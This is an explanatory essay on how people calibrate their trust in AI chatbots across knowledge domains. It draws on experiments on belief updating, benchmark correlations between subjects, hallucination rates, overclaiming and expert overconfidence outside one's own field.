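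After trying two models, a user correctly concludes that the first can do only arithmetic and that the second can do harder mathematics, but then assumes that the second can do all mathematics. Suppose there are three kinds of questions, with 100 of each. The user gives the first model only the arithmetic questions, and it answers all 100 correctly. The user gives the second model all 300 questions, and it answers 200 correctly, so its accuracy in use is 67%.

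Whether the user is worse off depends on how much harm the errors do. The second model gives 100 more right answers and 100 more wrong ones. The extra right answers may be worth having for a user who is doing homework and can check the answers in the back of the book, but a user who is designing a bridge would be better off with the weaker model.

The researchers then compared eight real models by how well people's likely beliefs matched each model's right and wrong answers. When they weighted right and wrong answers equally, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569 out of 1. When they gave a wrong answer 99 times the weight of a right one, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored highest, at 0.392. They conclude that people can become overconfident in the most capable models, which is dangerous where mistakes have serious consequences.

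The evidence for this is thin. The gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca was only 0.013, the researchers sampled 500 pairs of questions, and their program predicted people's beliefs. They also divided each model's score by the highest score it could have earned given its own errors, so GPT-4 got almost no credit for making fewer errors. With a 99-to-1 weighting, the score mainly reflects how much people doubt the answers a model gets wrong. People would have given GPT-4's wrong answers roughly a 62% chance of being right and Alpaca's 61%. GPT-4 could still have caused less harm overall because it gave fewer wrong answers. All eight models are now old, so the ranking no longer matters much, but people may still make the same kind of mistake.

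In some examples, people's expectations do fail. People who saw the model Llama-2 correctly answer a question about David Hume's moral philosophy became more confident that it could tell which of two actions was clearly wrong, a stabbing or taking away a child's games as a punishment. The model answered incorrectly. If a person knew about Hume, that would be good evidence that they could answer the second question.

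### What is hard for people and what is hard for AI

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) attribute both the sparse changes and the mistaken ones to people judging an AI much as they would a student. People assume that a field such as mathematics depends on one underlying ability, so when an AI solves a hard problem, they expect it to solve easier ones. They may see mathematics and physics as related abilities but mathematics and literature as separate, which would explain why most random pairs changed nothing. People also assume that whatever is hard for humans is hard for AI, which Dreyfuss and Raux call *human projection*.

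The researchers gave ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version from August 2023) 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average adult, and it failed about as often on the problems people found easy as on those they found hard.

When 911 people estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving problems, they gave it about 90% on the easiest and 65% on the hardest. Their estimates fell by about 3 points for every 10-point rise in a problem's difficulty. Another 222 people predicted the performance of a random person, and their estimates fell by about 7 points for the same rise. People therefore seem to have expected problems that are harder for humans to be harder for ChatGPT too, though to a lesser degree.

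Most participants then saw ChatGPT's result on one other problem and could revise their estimate for a hard one. An error on an easy problem lowered expectations roughly 5 points more than an error on a hard problem, according to the estimated relationship with difficulty. Success on a hard problem raised expectations roughly 13 points more than success on an easy one. These inferences were mistaken for this version of ChatGPT, because its failures on easy problems were no more revealing than its failures on hard ones, though the same inferences would be sensible about a person.

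Experts and laypeople may draw different conclusions from the same chatbot error. A lawyer may regard a legal error as elementary and conclude that the chatbot is incompetent, while a layperson who learns of the error may think the question was difficult. If so, the lawyer will lose more trust in the chatbot, perhaps more than the error justifies. Dreyfuss and Raux did not compare experts with novices, so this remains a guess.

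### Choosing AI for everything

A person who sees many answers might learn that an AI's strengths differ from a human's. In another experiment, 117 participants assigned 60 math problems, one at a time, to a person or an AI, and saw whether their choice succeeded. People got 78% of the easy problems right and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI got 66% of both, so the best policy was to give the hard problems to the AI and the easy ones to people.

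About half of the participants read about an AI named Morgan that was presented as humanlike, and the rest read about a "black box". At the end, each participant chose who would do ten more problems of each kind.

| Final choice | Morgan | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| AI for both easy and hard problems | 34% | 15% |
| AI for hard problems only (the best choice) | 55% | 73% |

So after 60 decisions, many participants still assumed that an AI that did better on one kind of problem would do better on the other. The humanlike presentation seems to have encouraged this assumption. It also raised people's initial expectations, but the difference in the first row remained when the researchers controlled for those expectations.

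The evidence for the second row is weaker. An earlier round with 309 people also found that fewer participants chose the AI for everything when it was a black box, but it did not find that more of them made the best choice. The researchers thought many of those participants had misjudged which problems people would find hard, so they labelled the problems as grade-school or high-school level in the later round. The benefit may therefore depend on knowing how hard each kind of problem is for humans, which people working outside their field often don't know.

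### Mistakes that no person would make

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested whether the kind of mistake matters in ordinary use, working with Dewey, a chatbot on the website ParentData that answers questions about pregnancy and childcare. Dewey matches each question to a stock of answers that people have checked. When it fails, it usually gives good advice on the wrong subject.

The researchers showed five real exchanges with Dewey to 905 people who were parents, expecting a child or trying to have one. Everyone saw the same three useful answers, followed by two useless ones. Half of the participants saw useless answers that a reasonable person might give by mistake, and the other half saw stranger ones. For example, a parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on where to install the seat in the reasonable version, or on brands of baby food in the stranger one. Other parents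 had rated the two versions as about equally useless.

| | Reasonable mistakes | Strange mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles | 49% | 39% |
| Used the chatbot within three weeks | 3.3% | 1.3% |

Participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% more after strange mistakes than after reasonable ones, and their trust fell 75% more. The effect on the choice of link is fairly strong evidence that this affected what people did. The effect on later use is weaker evidence, because the percentages represent about 15 people in one group and six in the other.

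Dewey's overall accuracy was the same for both groups, so one group must have judged it less accurately than the other. But a parent who doesn't know how Dewey chooses its answers could reasonably see advice on baby food as a sign of a serious fault. The experiment shows that people react to how strange an error looks, but it is less clear from the results how much they should.

Outside their own field, people can easily see that baby food has nothing to do with car seats, but they cannot tell from the answer alone that a plausible drug dose is wrong. They may therefore lose trust in a chatbot over strange mistakes that do little harm because nobody acts on them, and keep trusting one whose mistakes are harder to see.

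### How far an error at home should lower trust elsewhere

None of these experiments shows how much a person *should* infer about a chatbot's ability in other fields. That depends on whether a chatbot that is poor in one field is likely to be poor in others.

Suppose a chatbot is either 70% or 95% accurate, and equally accurate in every field. The user has no idea which kind it is and gives each possibility even odds, so they expect it to be right 82.5% of the time. They then check ten answers in their home field and find three errors. The probability of any particular sequence of three wrong answers and seven right ones is:

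- 0.30³ × 0.70⁷ ≈ 0.00222 for the weaker model
- 0.05³ × 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.000087 for the stronger model

The weaker model is about 25 times as likely as the stronger one to produce this result. Since the odds were even at first, there is now about a 96% chance that the user has the weaker model. In any other field, they should expect an accuracy of 0.96 × 70% + 0.04 × 95%, or about 71%.

| Errors in ten home answers | Chance that it is the weaker model | Expected accuracy in other fields |
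|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 93.9% |
| 1 | 28% | 88.1% |
| 2 | 76% | 76.1% |
| 3 | 96% | 70.9% |

A user who finds one error in ten answers should expect more of the chatbot in other fields, because a weaker model would usually make more errors. If they followed Crichton's maxim, "false in one thing, false in everything", they would expect less of it.

The example also suggests one reason wrong answers change beliefs more often than right ones. The accuracy a user should expect falls from 82.5% to 73.6% if the first answer is wrong, but rises only to 84.4% if it is right. Errors are rarer than right answers for both models, so each one is more informative. Ignoring a wrong answer is therefore a larger mistake in this example than ignoring a right one, which leaves the user's estimate nearly correct.

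Now suppose that the chatbot's accuracy is independent across fields, so it could be 70% accurate in law and 95% accurate in medicine. Three legal errors still lower the accuracy the user should expect in law to about 71%, but the expected accuracy in medicine stays at 82.5%. Ignoring errors in one's own field when judging the chatbot in other fields is therefore a mistake only if accuracy is correlated across fields.

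For correlations in between, the rule in this example is simple:

fall in expected accuracy elsewhere = correlation × fall in expected accuracy at home

If the correlation between subjects is 0.5, a fall of about 12 points in the subject with the errors should produce a fall of about 6 points in the other. In the betting game, bets fell by 0.94 cents on the subject with the errors and 0.53 cents on the other, as if players thought the correlation was about 0.56. The comparison is loose because a bet is not an estimate of accuracy.

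### When the home questions are harder

The calculation assumes that the home questions are no harder than the others, but experts often ask harder questions in their own field. Suppose the weaker model answers 50% of an accountant's questions about obscure tax reliefs correctly and the stronger one 75%, while on ordinary questions in other fields they are still right 70% and 95% of the time. Three errors in ten answers are now about twice as likely to come from the stronger model as from the weaker one. The accountant should therefore expect the model to be right about 87% of the time elsewhere, which is higher than they would have expected before seeing the errors.

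An expert who finds several errors in a chatbot's answers about their own field and keeps trusting it on other subjects may be reasoning well. But they need to know how hard their questions are for the chatbot, and the mathematics experiments suggest that people judge this difficulty poorly.

The user's starting beliefs also matter. Someone who was 90% sure of having the stronger model would at first expect 92.5% accuracy, and three errors in ten home questions of ordinary difficulty should lower that to about 77%. Real users' starting beliefs differ. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment with one assistant and three unrelated tasks, people who were one point more trusting of automation on a five-point scale expected the assistant to be about 8 percentage points more accurate. Two people who see the same errors can therefore reasonably end up with different levels of trust, at least until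 they have seen many more answers.

### Whether accuracy in one field predicts accuracy in another

Models that score well in one subject tend to score well in others. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, analysed the results of 4,272 models on 56 subjects, including law, history and mathematics, from a standard multiple-choice test. Across all pairs of subjects, the median correlation between models' scores was 0.92, and the lowest was 0.49.

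Other studies also find that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. If each benchmark reflected that factor equally, any two would have a correlation of about 0.75. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites an earlier study of 29 models that found a lower average correlation of 0.56.

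Applying these figures to the user who found three errors in ten gives a rough idea of how much they matter:

| Correlation between fields | Expected accuracy elsewhere |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 82.5% |
| 0.49 | 76.8% |
| 0.56 | 76.0% |
| 0.75 | 73.8% |
| 0.92 | 71.9% |
| 1 (the same in every field) | 70.9% |

Even the lowest published correlation would justify trusting a chatbot somewhat less in other fields after seeing it make errors in one's own. A user who knows nothing about the model and ignores those errors is therefore probably making a mistake.

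But most users know something about the model. About 98% of the models that Xie and colleagues studied were community-made variants of a few open models, and they ranged from very small to very large. In a group with such a wide range, the strong models beat the weak ones at nearly everything, which raises the correlations between abilities. Someone who knows they are using one of today's leading chatbots can rule out most of the weak models. The correlations among the remaining models are probably lower, so an error in the user's own field should reduce their trust in the chatbot's answers in other fields less than the table suggests.

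Even when models' scores in two subjects are highly correlated, a model may be much more accurate in one than in the other. Xie and colleagues found that models did much better on marketing than on abstract algebra. A model that is better than most at one is usually better than most at the other, but it may still get far more algebra questions wrong. A mathematician who has seen those errors should not expect the same error rate in marketing.

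### Where leading models differ

Leading models have different strengths. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that one number per model predicts most benchmark scores well. But it also describes an analysis that found a second pattern, common in Anthropic's Claude models, of strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics. A programmer impressed by such a model's code might expect too much of its mathematics.

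*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) compares models' knowledge across fields more directly. Its test has 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics in six fields. Models answer without searching the web, under instructions that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. The main score is the percentage of questions a model answers correctly minus the percentage it answers wrongly.

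No model came first in every field. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences; GPT-5.1 led in business; and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. A smaller model, Grok 4 Fast, ranked 16th overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. These rankings don't show the size of the differences between models, which could be small.

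The best accuracy on the same test rose from 39% in the original paper to 67% in September 2026, achieved by Claude Fable 5.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page. The firm still compares models by field, but it scales the scores separately within each field. Readers can therefore see which model is strongest in law, but not whether that model is more reliable in law than in medicine, which is what a lawyer asking about a drug needs to know.

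### Ignorance and guessing

An error can show that a chatbot lacks knowledge of the subject or that it tends to guess when it should admit ignorance. Jackson and colleagues measure the tendency to guess with a *hallucination rate*. They take the questions a model fails to answer correctly and calculate the share on which it gives a wrong answer rather than a partial answer or none.

Low accuracy and a high hallucination rate don't always occur together. Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39% of the questions correctly in the original test, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly but had a hallucination rate of 26%. Some models that did well on general measures of capability scored poorly for reliability on the test because they guessed so often.

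Current models differ even more. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at their highest effort setting. The lowest rate it listed in September was 1%, for a small model called MiniCPM5-1B. If each of these two OpenAI models answered 80 of a user's 100 questions correctly, GPT-5.6 Sol would give wrong answers to about 18 of the other 20 and GPT-6 Astra to about ten. Real questions are mostly easier than those in the test, and a chatbot that can search the web may guess less, so the actual numbers could be quite different.

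This gives a lawyer reason to treat a made-up court case as a warning about other subjects too, and an outdated answer mainly as a warning about law. It is less certain that a tendency to guess carries over from one subject to another. The field scores in *AA-Omniscience* combine accuracy with guessing, so they can't show whether a model that guesses often in law also does so in medicine.

### One answer and repeated errors

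Vafa and colleagues' finding is compatible with distrust spreading in the betting game. A single confident error had no clear effect in that game either, but the test of whether distrust spreads used several errors, and small changes in belief can add up.

Biswas and colleagues' results support this. After each answer, their participants changed their estimate of the assistant's accuracy in the right direction, but by only about half as much as they should have according to probability theory. If people adjust their estimates this little, a single error may produce a change too small to notice or report, while five errors produce a clear one. The researchers measured these changes within each task, so their results don't show that people also underadjust between tasks.

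The players also had more reason to react than Vafa and colleagues' participants, who received a fixed payment and judged a hypothetical model. The players lost money on errors that the system had presented with high confidence, and they knew that the same system would answer the next question.

The two studies also measured different things. Vafa and colleagues counted how often a belief changed at all, while the game measured the average bet. If a fifth of the players had cut their bets on the other subject by 2.5 cents and the rest had changed nothing, the average would still have fallen by half a cent. Most people may therefore have kept the two subjects separate even in the game.

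Some evidence suggests that people expect an AI's abilities to be more connected than they are. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not. Biswas and colleagues describe experiments by Richardson and others in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms. By contrast, the random pairs in Vafa and colleagues' pilot could combine subjects as unrelated as a sitcom and arithmetic. An answer about one such subject is weak evidence of ability in the other.

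Occasional use of a chatbot may resemble the survey more than the game. Someone might catch one legal error in March and another in June without either one changing what they expect of its medical advice. Two errors in ten answers should matter, as the example showed, but a person has to remember the other eight answers to know the error rate.

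## Tested knowledge, self-rated expertise and confidence outside one's field

A lawyer who asks a chatbot about a drug has to judge both the chatbot's knowledge and whether they know enough medicine themselves to notice a wrong answer or overrule it. Years of being right about the law might make them too confident about medicine.

Overconfidence could lead to opposite mistakes. A lawyer might reject good medical advice because it conflicts with their own opinion, or accept bad advice because nothing looks wrong and they believe they would have spotted an error.

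Users would usually lose more correct answers by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. In the example with 100 answers, if the user outside their field rejected ten more right answers, they would have seven fewer correct, because their own replacements are right only 30% of the time. If they accepted all ten wrong answers instead of 8.5, they would lose less than half a correct answer. However, a single wrong dose could matter more than all of these lost answers.

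To find out whether experts make either mistake, researchers need to distinguish *tested knowledge*, which they measure with questions that have known answers, from *self-rated expertise*, which is how much people say they know.

### Thirty students and eight news topics

Li, Chen and Demartini (2026), in *The Impact of AI Generated Content on Decision Making*, studied how 30 university students changed their opinions after reading a mix of AI-generated and human-written texts. Half of the students were in chemical or environmental engineering. The researchers assumed these students knew more chemistry but did not test them. They asked all the students how familiar they felt with each topic.

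Four of the eight topics required some knowledge of chemistry: biodegradable plastic, carcinogenic chemicals, a chemical leak in Ohio, and PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. The others were the legalisation of LSD, a ban on TikTok, AI-generated art and drug injection sites.

For each topic, students read a short description and answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether they supported a ban. They then read five texts, said whether they had changed their minds, and saw the texts again, this time labeled as human-written or AI-generated. For half of the topics, the researchers swapped the labels.

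Nearly nine in ten students changed at least one opinion. Students who felt more familiar with a topic were less likely to change their minds about it. If the analysis used the original five-point scale, each extra point of familiarity lowered the odds of a change by about 39%, which would reduce a 50% chance to about 38%.

Li and colleagues mainly conclude that students changed their minds less on the chemistry topics because those without training could not follow the arguments and kept their first opinion. The statistics give this little support, since neither the type of topic nor the student's subject is among the significant predictors they list. With only 30 students, the study could easily have missed an effect of chemistry training, but its clearest result concerns how familiar students felt, not what they had studied.

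The study can't show whether AI or human text was more persuasive, because students read both kinds on every topic. The effect of swapping the labels is also unclear, because it made students less likely to change their minds according to the paper's text, but its table indicates the opposite. The researchers also swapped the labels on the same four topics for everyone, so those topics may have caused any difference.

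Li and colleagues' interviews with 22 of the students are more informative. Twelve thought AI-generated text was as useful as human-written text for making decisions. Three disliked using AI for this purpose but admitted it had helped them. None had noticed signs of AI in the texts before learning the true sources.

Students with chemistry training said they could check facts quickly and were less likely to be misled. Chemistry doctoral students focused on the chemistry rather than the author's conclusion, even on topics new to them. Students without the training either spent longer rereading or decided without fully understanding the material. But even the trained students assumed the sources were accurate.

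The study did not test whether the students with training could spot errors, because the researchers had checked every text for accuracy. It also doesn't show that students who kept their opinions relied too little on good advice, since a question such as whether to ban TikTok has no agreed right answer. The researchers didn't ask the chemists about another technical subject, such as contract law, so the study can't show whether their confidence in chemistry carried over to a field they didn't know.

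### Claiming to know things that do not exist

Feeling familiar with a subject can be misleading. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) studied *overclaiming*, which is claiming to know things that do not exist. According to the magazine *The Psychologist*, they ran five studies with 570 participants and used invented terms such as "meta-toxin".

People who thought they knew a lot about finance were more likely to claim knowledge of invented financial concepts, even when the researchers accounted for participants' actual knowledge. Warning participants that some of the concepts were invented did not weaken this link.

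A further experiment, reported in MindBlog's *Overclaiming* (2015), suggests that feeling expert causes overclaiming. Participants took either an easy or a difficult geography quiz. Those who took the easy one felt more expert and were more likely to say they knew places that did not exist. The quiz can't have taught them about those places, so the feeling of expertise is the likely cause.

People who felt they knew a lot about biology overclaimed specifically about biology, so these results do not show that expertise in one field makes people overclaim in another. A lawyer who feels expert in law may overclaim about law, but the study gives no reason to expect them to overclaim about medicine unless they also feel they know medicine.

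The strongest qualification comes from the same researchers. *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2024) combined 17 studies and found that people who actually knew more about a subject overclaimed less. This protection was "modest", according to the journal's newsletter (OBHDP, 2024). It was stronger among people who felt expert. Knowing a subject and feeling that one knows it often go together, but they have opposite effects on overclaiming. A pharmacist judging advice on drugs has both the knowledge and the feeling, while a lawyer who reads a lot of health news may have only the feeling.

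None of these experiments involved chatbots, but overclaiming could help explain why someone accepts bad advice. If a chatbot invents a plausible medical term, a person who feels they know medicine may think they recognise it and not look it up. But they might be more careful with a real prescription than with a list of terms in a questionnaire.

### Experts who judge questions in other fields

Philosophers have written more directly about experts who leave their own field. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) defines trespassers as experts who pass judgment in a field where they lack competence. His leading example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for his campaign against nuclear weapons, then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. When medical researchers found no such benefit, Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science.

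Ballantyne defines an expert as someone who has enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence. He argues that a person who realises they lack either has a reason to be less confident, unless they can show that the lack doesn't matter in the case at hand.

People who judge a question outside their own field might defend doing so by saying that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, as most people would say of astrology, that evidence from their own field already settles the question, or that their skills carry over. Ballantyne thinks people seldom have good grounds for any of these defences. Outsiders who dismiss a field often don't understand it, and if the evidence were conclusive, it would be odd for experts still to be arguing.

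He expects the appeal to transferable skills to be one of the most common defences. He objects that an outsider has no record of good judgment in the new field and often lacks the background knowledge that general skills require. For example, a lawyer may know to consider other explanations but know too little medicine to think of any. People can also apply a skill where it doesn't fit. When researchers told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old its captain was, about three-quarters gave a number. The developers who cut the "marketing spin" from a web article may have made a similar mistake.

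Many questions draw on several fields, so experts can go beyond their own without noticing. Whether an employer may dismiss someone who is ill, for example, can depend on both law and medicine. A lawyer might correctly state the legal rule and then misjudge how long the illness is likely to last.

Ballantyne accepts that experts may look into another field, but objects to their holding confident opinions about it. So a lawyer isn't trespassing by asking a chatbot about a drug, but may be by confidently overruling its answer. He mainly advises experts to acquire expertise in the other field too, or to hold confident opinions only on questions that don't depend on that field. He also suggests working with someone from the field who can test their ideas, though he acknowledges that an outsider may be unable to tell whether a colleague represents the field well. An outsider who used a chatbot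 in this role could face the same problem.

Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* criticizes Ballantyne for relying on anecdotes, authority and conjecture, and asks who gets to decide where a field's boundaries lie. The complaint about evidence is fair, because Pauling is a memorable case only in that he was wrong, and Ballantyne does not count the outsiders who turned out to be right. Where the boundaries lie matters less for drug doses, since few people would dispute that pharmacists know more about them than lawyers do.

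A bigger difficulty is that Ballantyne's main argument concerns how confident outsiders should be, not how confident they usually are. He attributes trespassers' failure to notice their mistakes to the *Dunning-Kruger effect*, the tendency of people who know little about a subject to overestimate their performance in it. But training in one field may teach people to respect knowledge in others. In *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf*, Ballantyne and Dunning describe a study in which people who lacked basic knowledge of the scientific method were mostly dismissive of scientists, while those who understood it well were more willing to defer to them. Experts from other fields might therefore be more willing than laypeople to accept good advice.

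### How far skill travels

In *The brittleness of expertise and why it matters*, Kilov (2020) argues that expertise is brittle, meaning it often fails when the task changes even slightly. If so, experts have little reason to expect their judgment to work in another field. Kilov suggests that Gell-Mann amnesia, if it exists, would show brittleness in both the journalist who writes about an unfamiliar subject and the expert who reads the article.

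Much of his evidence comes from people whose skills seem like they should carry over. Air-traffic controllers keep track of many aircraft at once, but in one experiment they were no better than other people at keeping track of shapes and colours. Skilled players of Tetris, a video game about fitting falling blocks together, were better than less skilled players at mentally rotating the game's own shapes but not other shapes. Surgeons' experience of keyhole operations did not predict how well they did on a simulator of them.

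Experts can also struggle when their own field changes. Expert accountants were worse than novices at applying a new tax law that replaced a rule they knew. Changes to the rules of bridge hurt expert players more than novices, though this is weaker evidence because the experts had more skill to lose and may still have played better than the novices.

Kilov also explains why general advice on critical thinking may not help much. He knows that a good study of mathematics teaching needs a control group of similar children. But children differ in many ways, and only someone who knows the research can say which differences matter. A scientist checking a chatbot's answer in another field has the same problem. This may partly explain why the scientists in the GPQA study did so poorly outside their own subjects, even with half an hour to search the web.

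The strongest objection to the view that expertise is brittle is that some skills carry over to other fields. Kilov concedes that reading does, although he would probably struggle with a physics paper. Ballantyne describes an experiment in which historians and high-school students interpreted conflicting documents about a battle in the American Revolution. Specialists in American history did best, but historians of other places and periods did better than the students. They knew to ask who had written each document and why, and the same questions would be useful for a chatbot's sources. How brittle expertise is therefore depends on the skill and on how different the new task is.

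Even very brittle expertise would not by itself make people overconfident. A surgeon who knows that their skill is limited to surgery may be especially careful about legal advice. Kilov's evidence shows that experts can perform badly on unfamiliar tasks, but it does not show that they fail to expect this.

Other research suggests that experts can be poor judges of what influences them, even in their own field. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*, describes an experiment in which researchers altered a property's listing price before showing it to estate agents and students, who then valued the property. The price influenced the agents as much as it influenced the students, but the students admitted this and the agents largely denied it. Experts who accept a chatbot's suggestion may likewise believe they reached the conclusion themselves. Requarth notes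 that nobody has yet followed scientists using AI in their own field to see whether their thinking shifts without their noticing.

### Knowing about AI is a different expertise

Someone who knows little about medicine may know a lot about chatbots. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) tested whether people who used ChatGPT could judge how well they had done, and whether those who said they understood AI judged more accurately.

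In one experiment, 246 Americans answered 20 logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT law-school admission test and had to consult ChatGPT-4o at least once for each one. They averaged 13.0 correct answers, compared with 9.5 in an earlier study of 3,543 people without AI, but they thought they had got 16.5 right. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7, so they would have done slightly better by copying its answers.

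They could recognise their own errors to a small degree. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated their confidence at 82 on average when right and 77 when wrong.

The second experiment had 452 participants, some with ChatGPT and some without. The researchers promised participants a small bonus for accurately estimating their own scores.

| | Actual score out of 20 | Participants' own estimate | Overestimate |
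|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

In the second experiment, ChatGPT raised scores by more than three points, but participants overestimated their scores by almost the same amount with or without it. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that ChatGPT made people more overconfident in absolute terms.

Participants' other answers in the first experiment suggest that they were overconfident mainly in ChatGPT. After finishing, they guessed that it would have solved about 17.7 of the 20 questions alone, four more than it averaged. Some people must have entered numbers above 20, but groups whose answers varied much less gave similar averages. Participants thought they would have solved 11.6 without AI, the same as they had predicted beforehand.

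In *The LLM Fallacy*, Kim, Yu and Yi (2026) propose another source of overconfidence. They argue that people mistake work they produced with a language model for proof of their own ability, but they offer no controlled test of this. If people had made this mistake in Fernandes and colleagues' experiment, their estimates of how they would do without AI should have risen after they used ChatGPT, but the estimates did not rise. People might still come to overestimate their own ability after months of using a chatbot, or on tasks where it is harder to tell who did the work.

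Using ChatGPT may also change who is overconfident. In the earlier sample without AI, weaker performers overestimated themselves more, as the Dunning-Kruger effect predicts. Fernandes and colleagues found no such effect in their statistical model of people using ChatGPT. The weakest scorers in that group still overestimated their scores by about 4.5 points, compared with 1.7 for the strongest, but in the model the group's general overconfidence accounted for this gap. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) argues that the effect is absent because AI separates what people can produce from what they can do themselves. Ballantyne's explanation for why outsiders miss their own mistakes may therefore apply less well when a chatbot supplies most of the answers.

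People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly were more confident and overestimated their scores somewhat more. The correlation between these ratings and overestimation was 0.21, so the ratings accounted for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation. The other two parts of the questionnaire, on evaluating AI critically and using it in practice, had no significant correlation with overestimation. Fernandes and colleagues advise caution because the correlations are small.

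The questionnaire measured self-rated expertise, and nobody tested whether participants understood AI. Those who reported high AI literacy may simply rate themselves highly on everything, including their test scores. This explanation is simpler than the one in HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, where one of the researchers says that higher AI literacy "brings more overconfidence". A correlation can't show that learning about AI makes anyone worse at judging their own performance.

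It is less surprising that self-rated AI knowledge didn't help. Someone who understands how language models work may know that they invent facts, and even roughly how often, which could help them decide how much to trust chatbots in general. But they need to know about drugs, or at least where to look up doses, to tell which dose is wrong.

Teaching people about AI may still improve how they use it. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI-literacy lesson improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task, but it also cites a 2025 study in which a short lesson did not reduce over-reliance on wrong answers from ChatGPT. Lessons that teach students to seek evidence seem more likely to help than lessons on how the models work, because evidence can make up for some missing knowledge.

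### Rejecting good advice or missing bad advice

No published study appears to have tested either mistake described at the start of this section by giving experienced professionals right and wrong chatbot answers on topics outside their field and measuring their self-confidence.

Some indirect evidence also suggests that self-confidence leads people to reject advice. In Li and colleagues' study, students who felt familiar with a topic changed their minds less. The researchers also cite a 2023 paper by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, which reports that an illusion of competence can hinder appropriate reliance on AI. When GPT-4.5 argued for a chosen answer in Jones and colleagues' experiment, initially confident students were less likely than unsure ones to end up agreeing with it. But the confident students were right and the chatbot was wrong, so their resistance was justified. To show that confidence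 causes under-reliance, researchers would need to observe people who are confident but wrong and who receive good advice.

The idea that people accept bad advice because they trust themselves to notice errors has had even less testing with chatbots. Fernandes and colleagues' participants were too confident in answers they had produced with ChatGPT, but the researchers didn't ask them to estimate how likely they were to catch its mistakes. About 59% said they relied on it heavily, often by copying in the question and accepting the answer, which looks more like trust in ChatGPT than trust in their own ability to notice errors. In the survey of knowledge workers, people with more confidence in their own ability even reported more critical thinking about AI's output, though mostly on tasks they did at work.

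A fairly simple experiment could test both ideas. Researchers could give lawyers either an easy or a difficult medical quiz, as Atir and colleagues did with geography, so that some felt more knowledgeable without having learned much medicine. All the lawyers would then see the same mix of right and wrong medical answers from a chatbot and could look anything up. If the more confident lawyers rejected more of the right answers, self-confidence would have caused under-reliance. If they looked up fewer answers and accepted more of the wrong ones, it would have caused over-reliance. Asking the lawyers beforehand how many errors they expected to catch would help show whether they over-relied because they overestimated their own vigilance.
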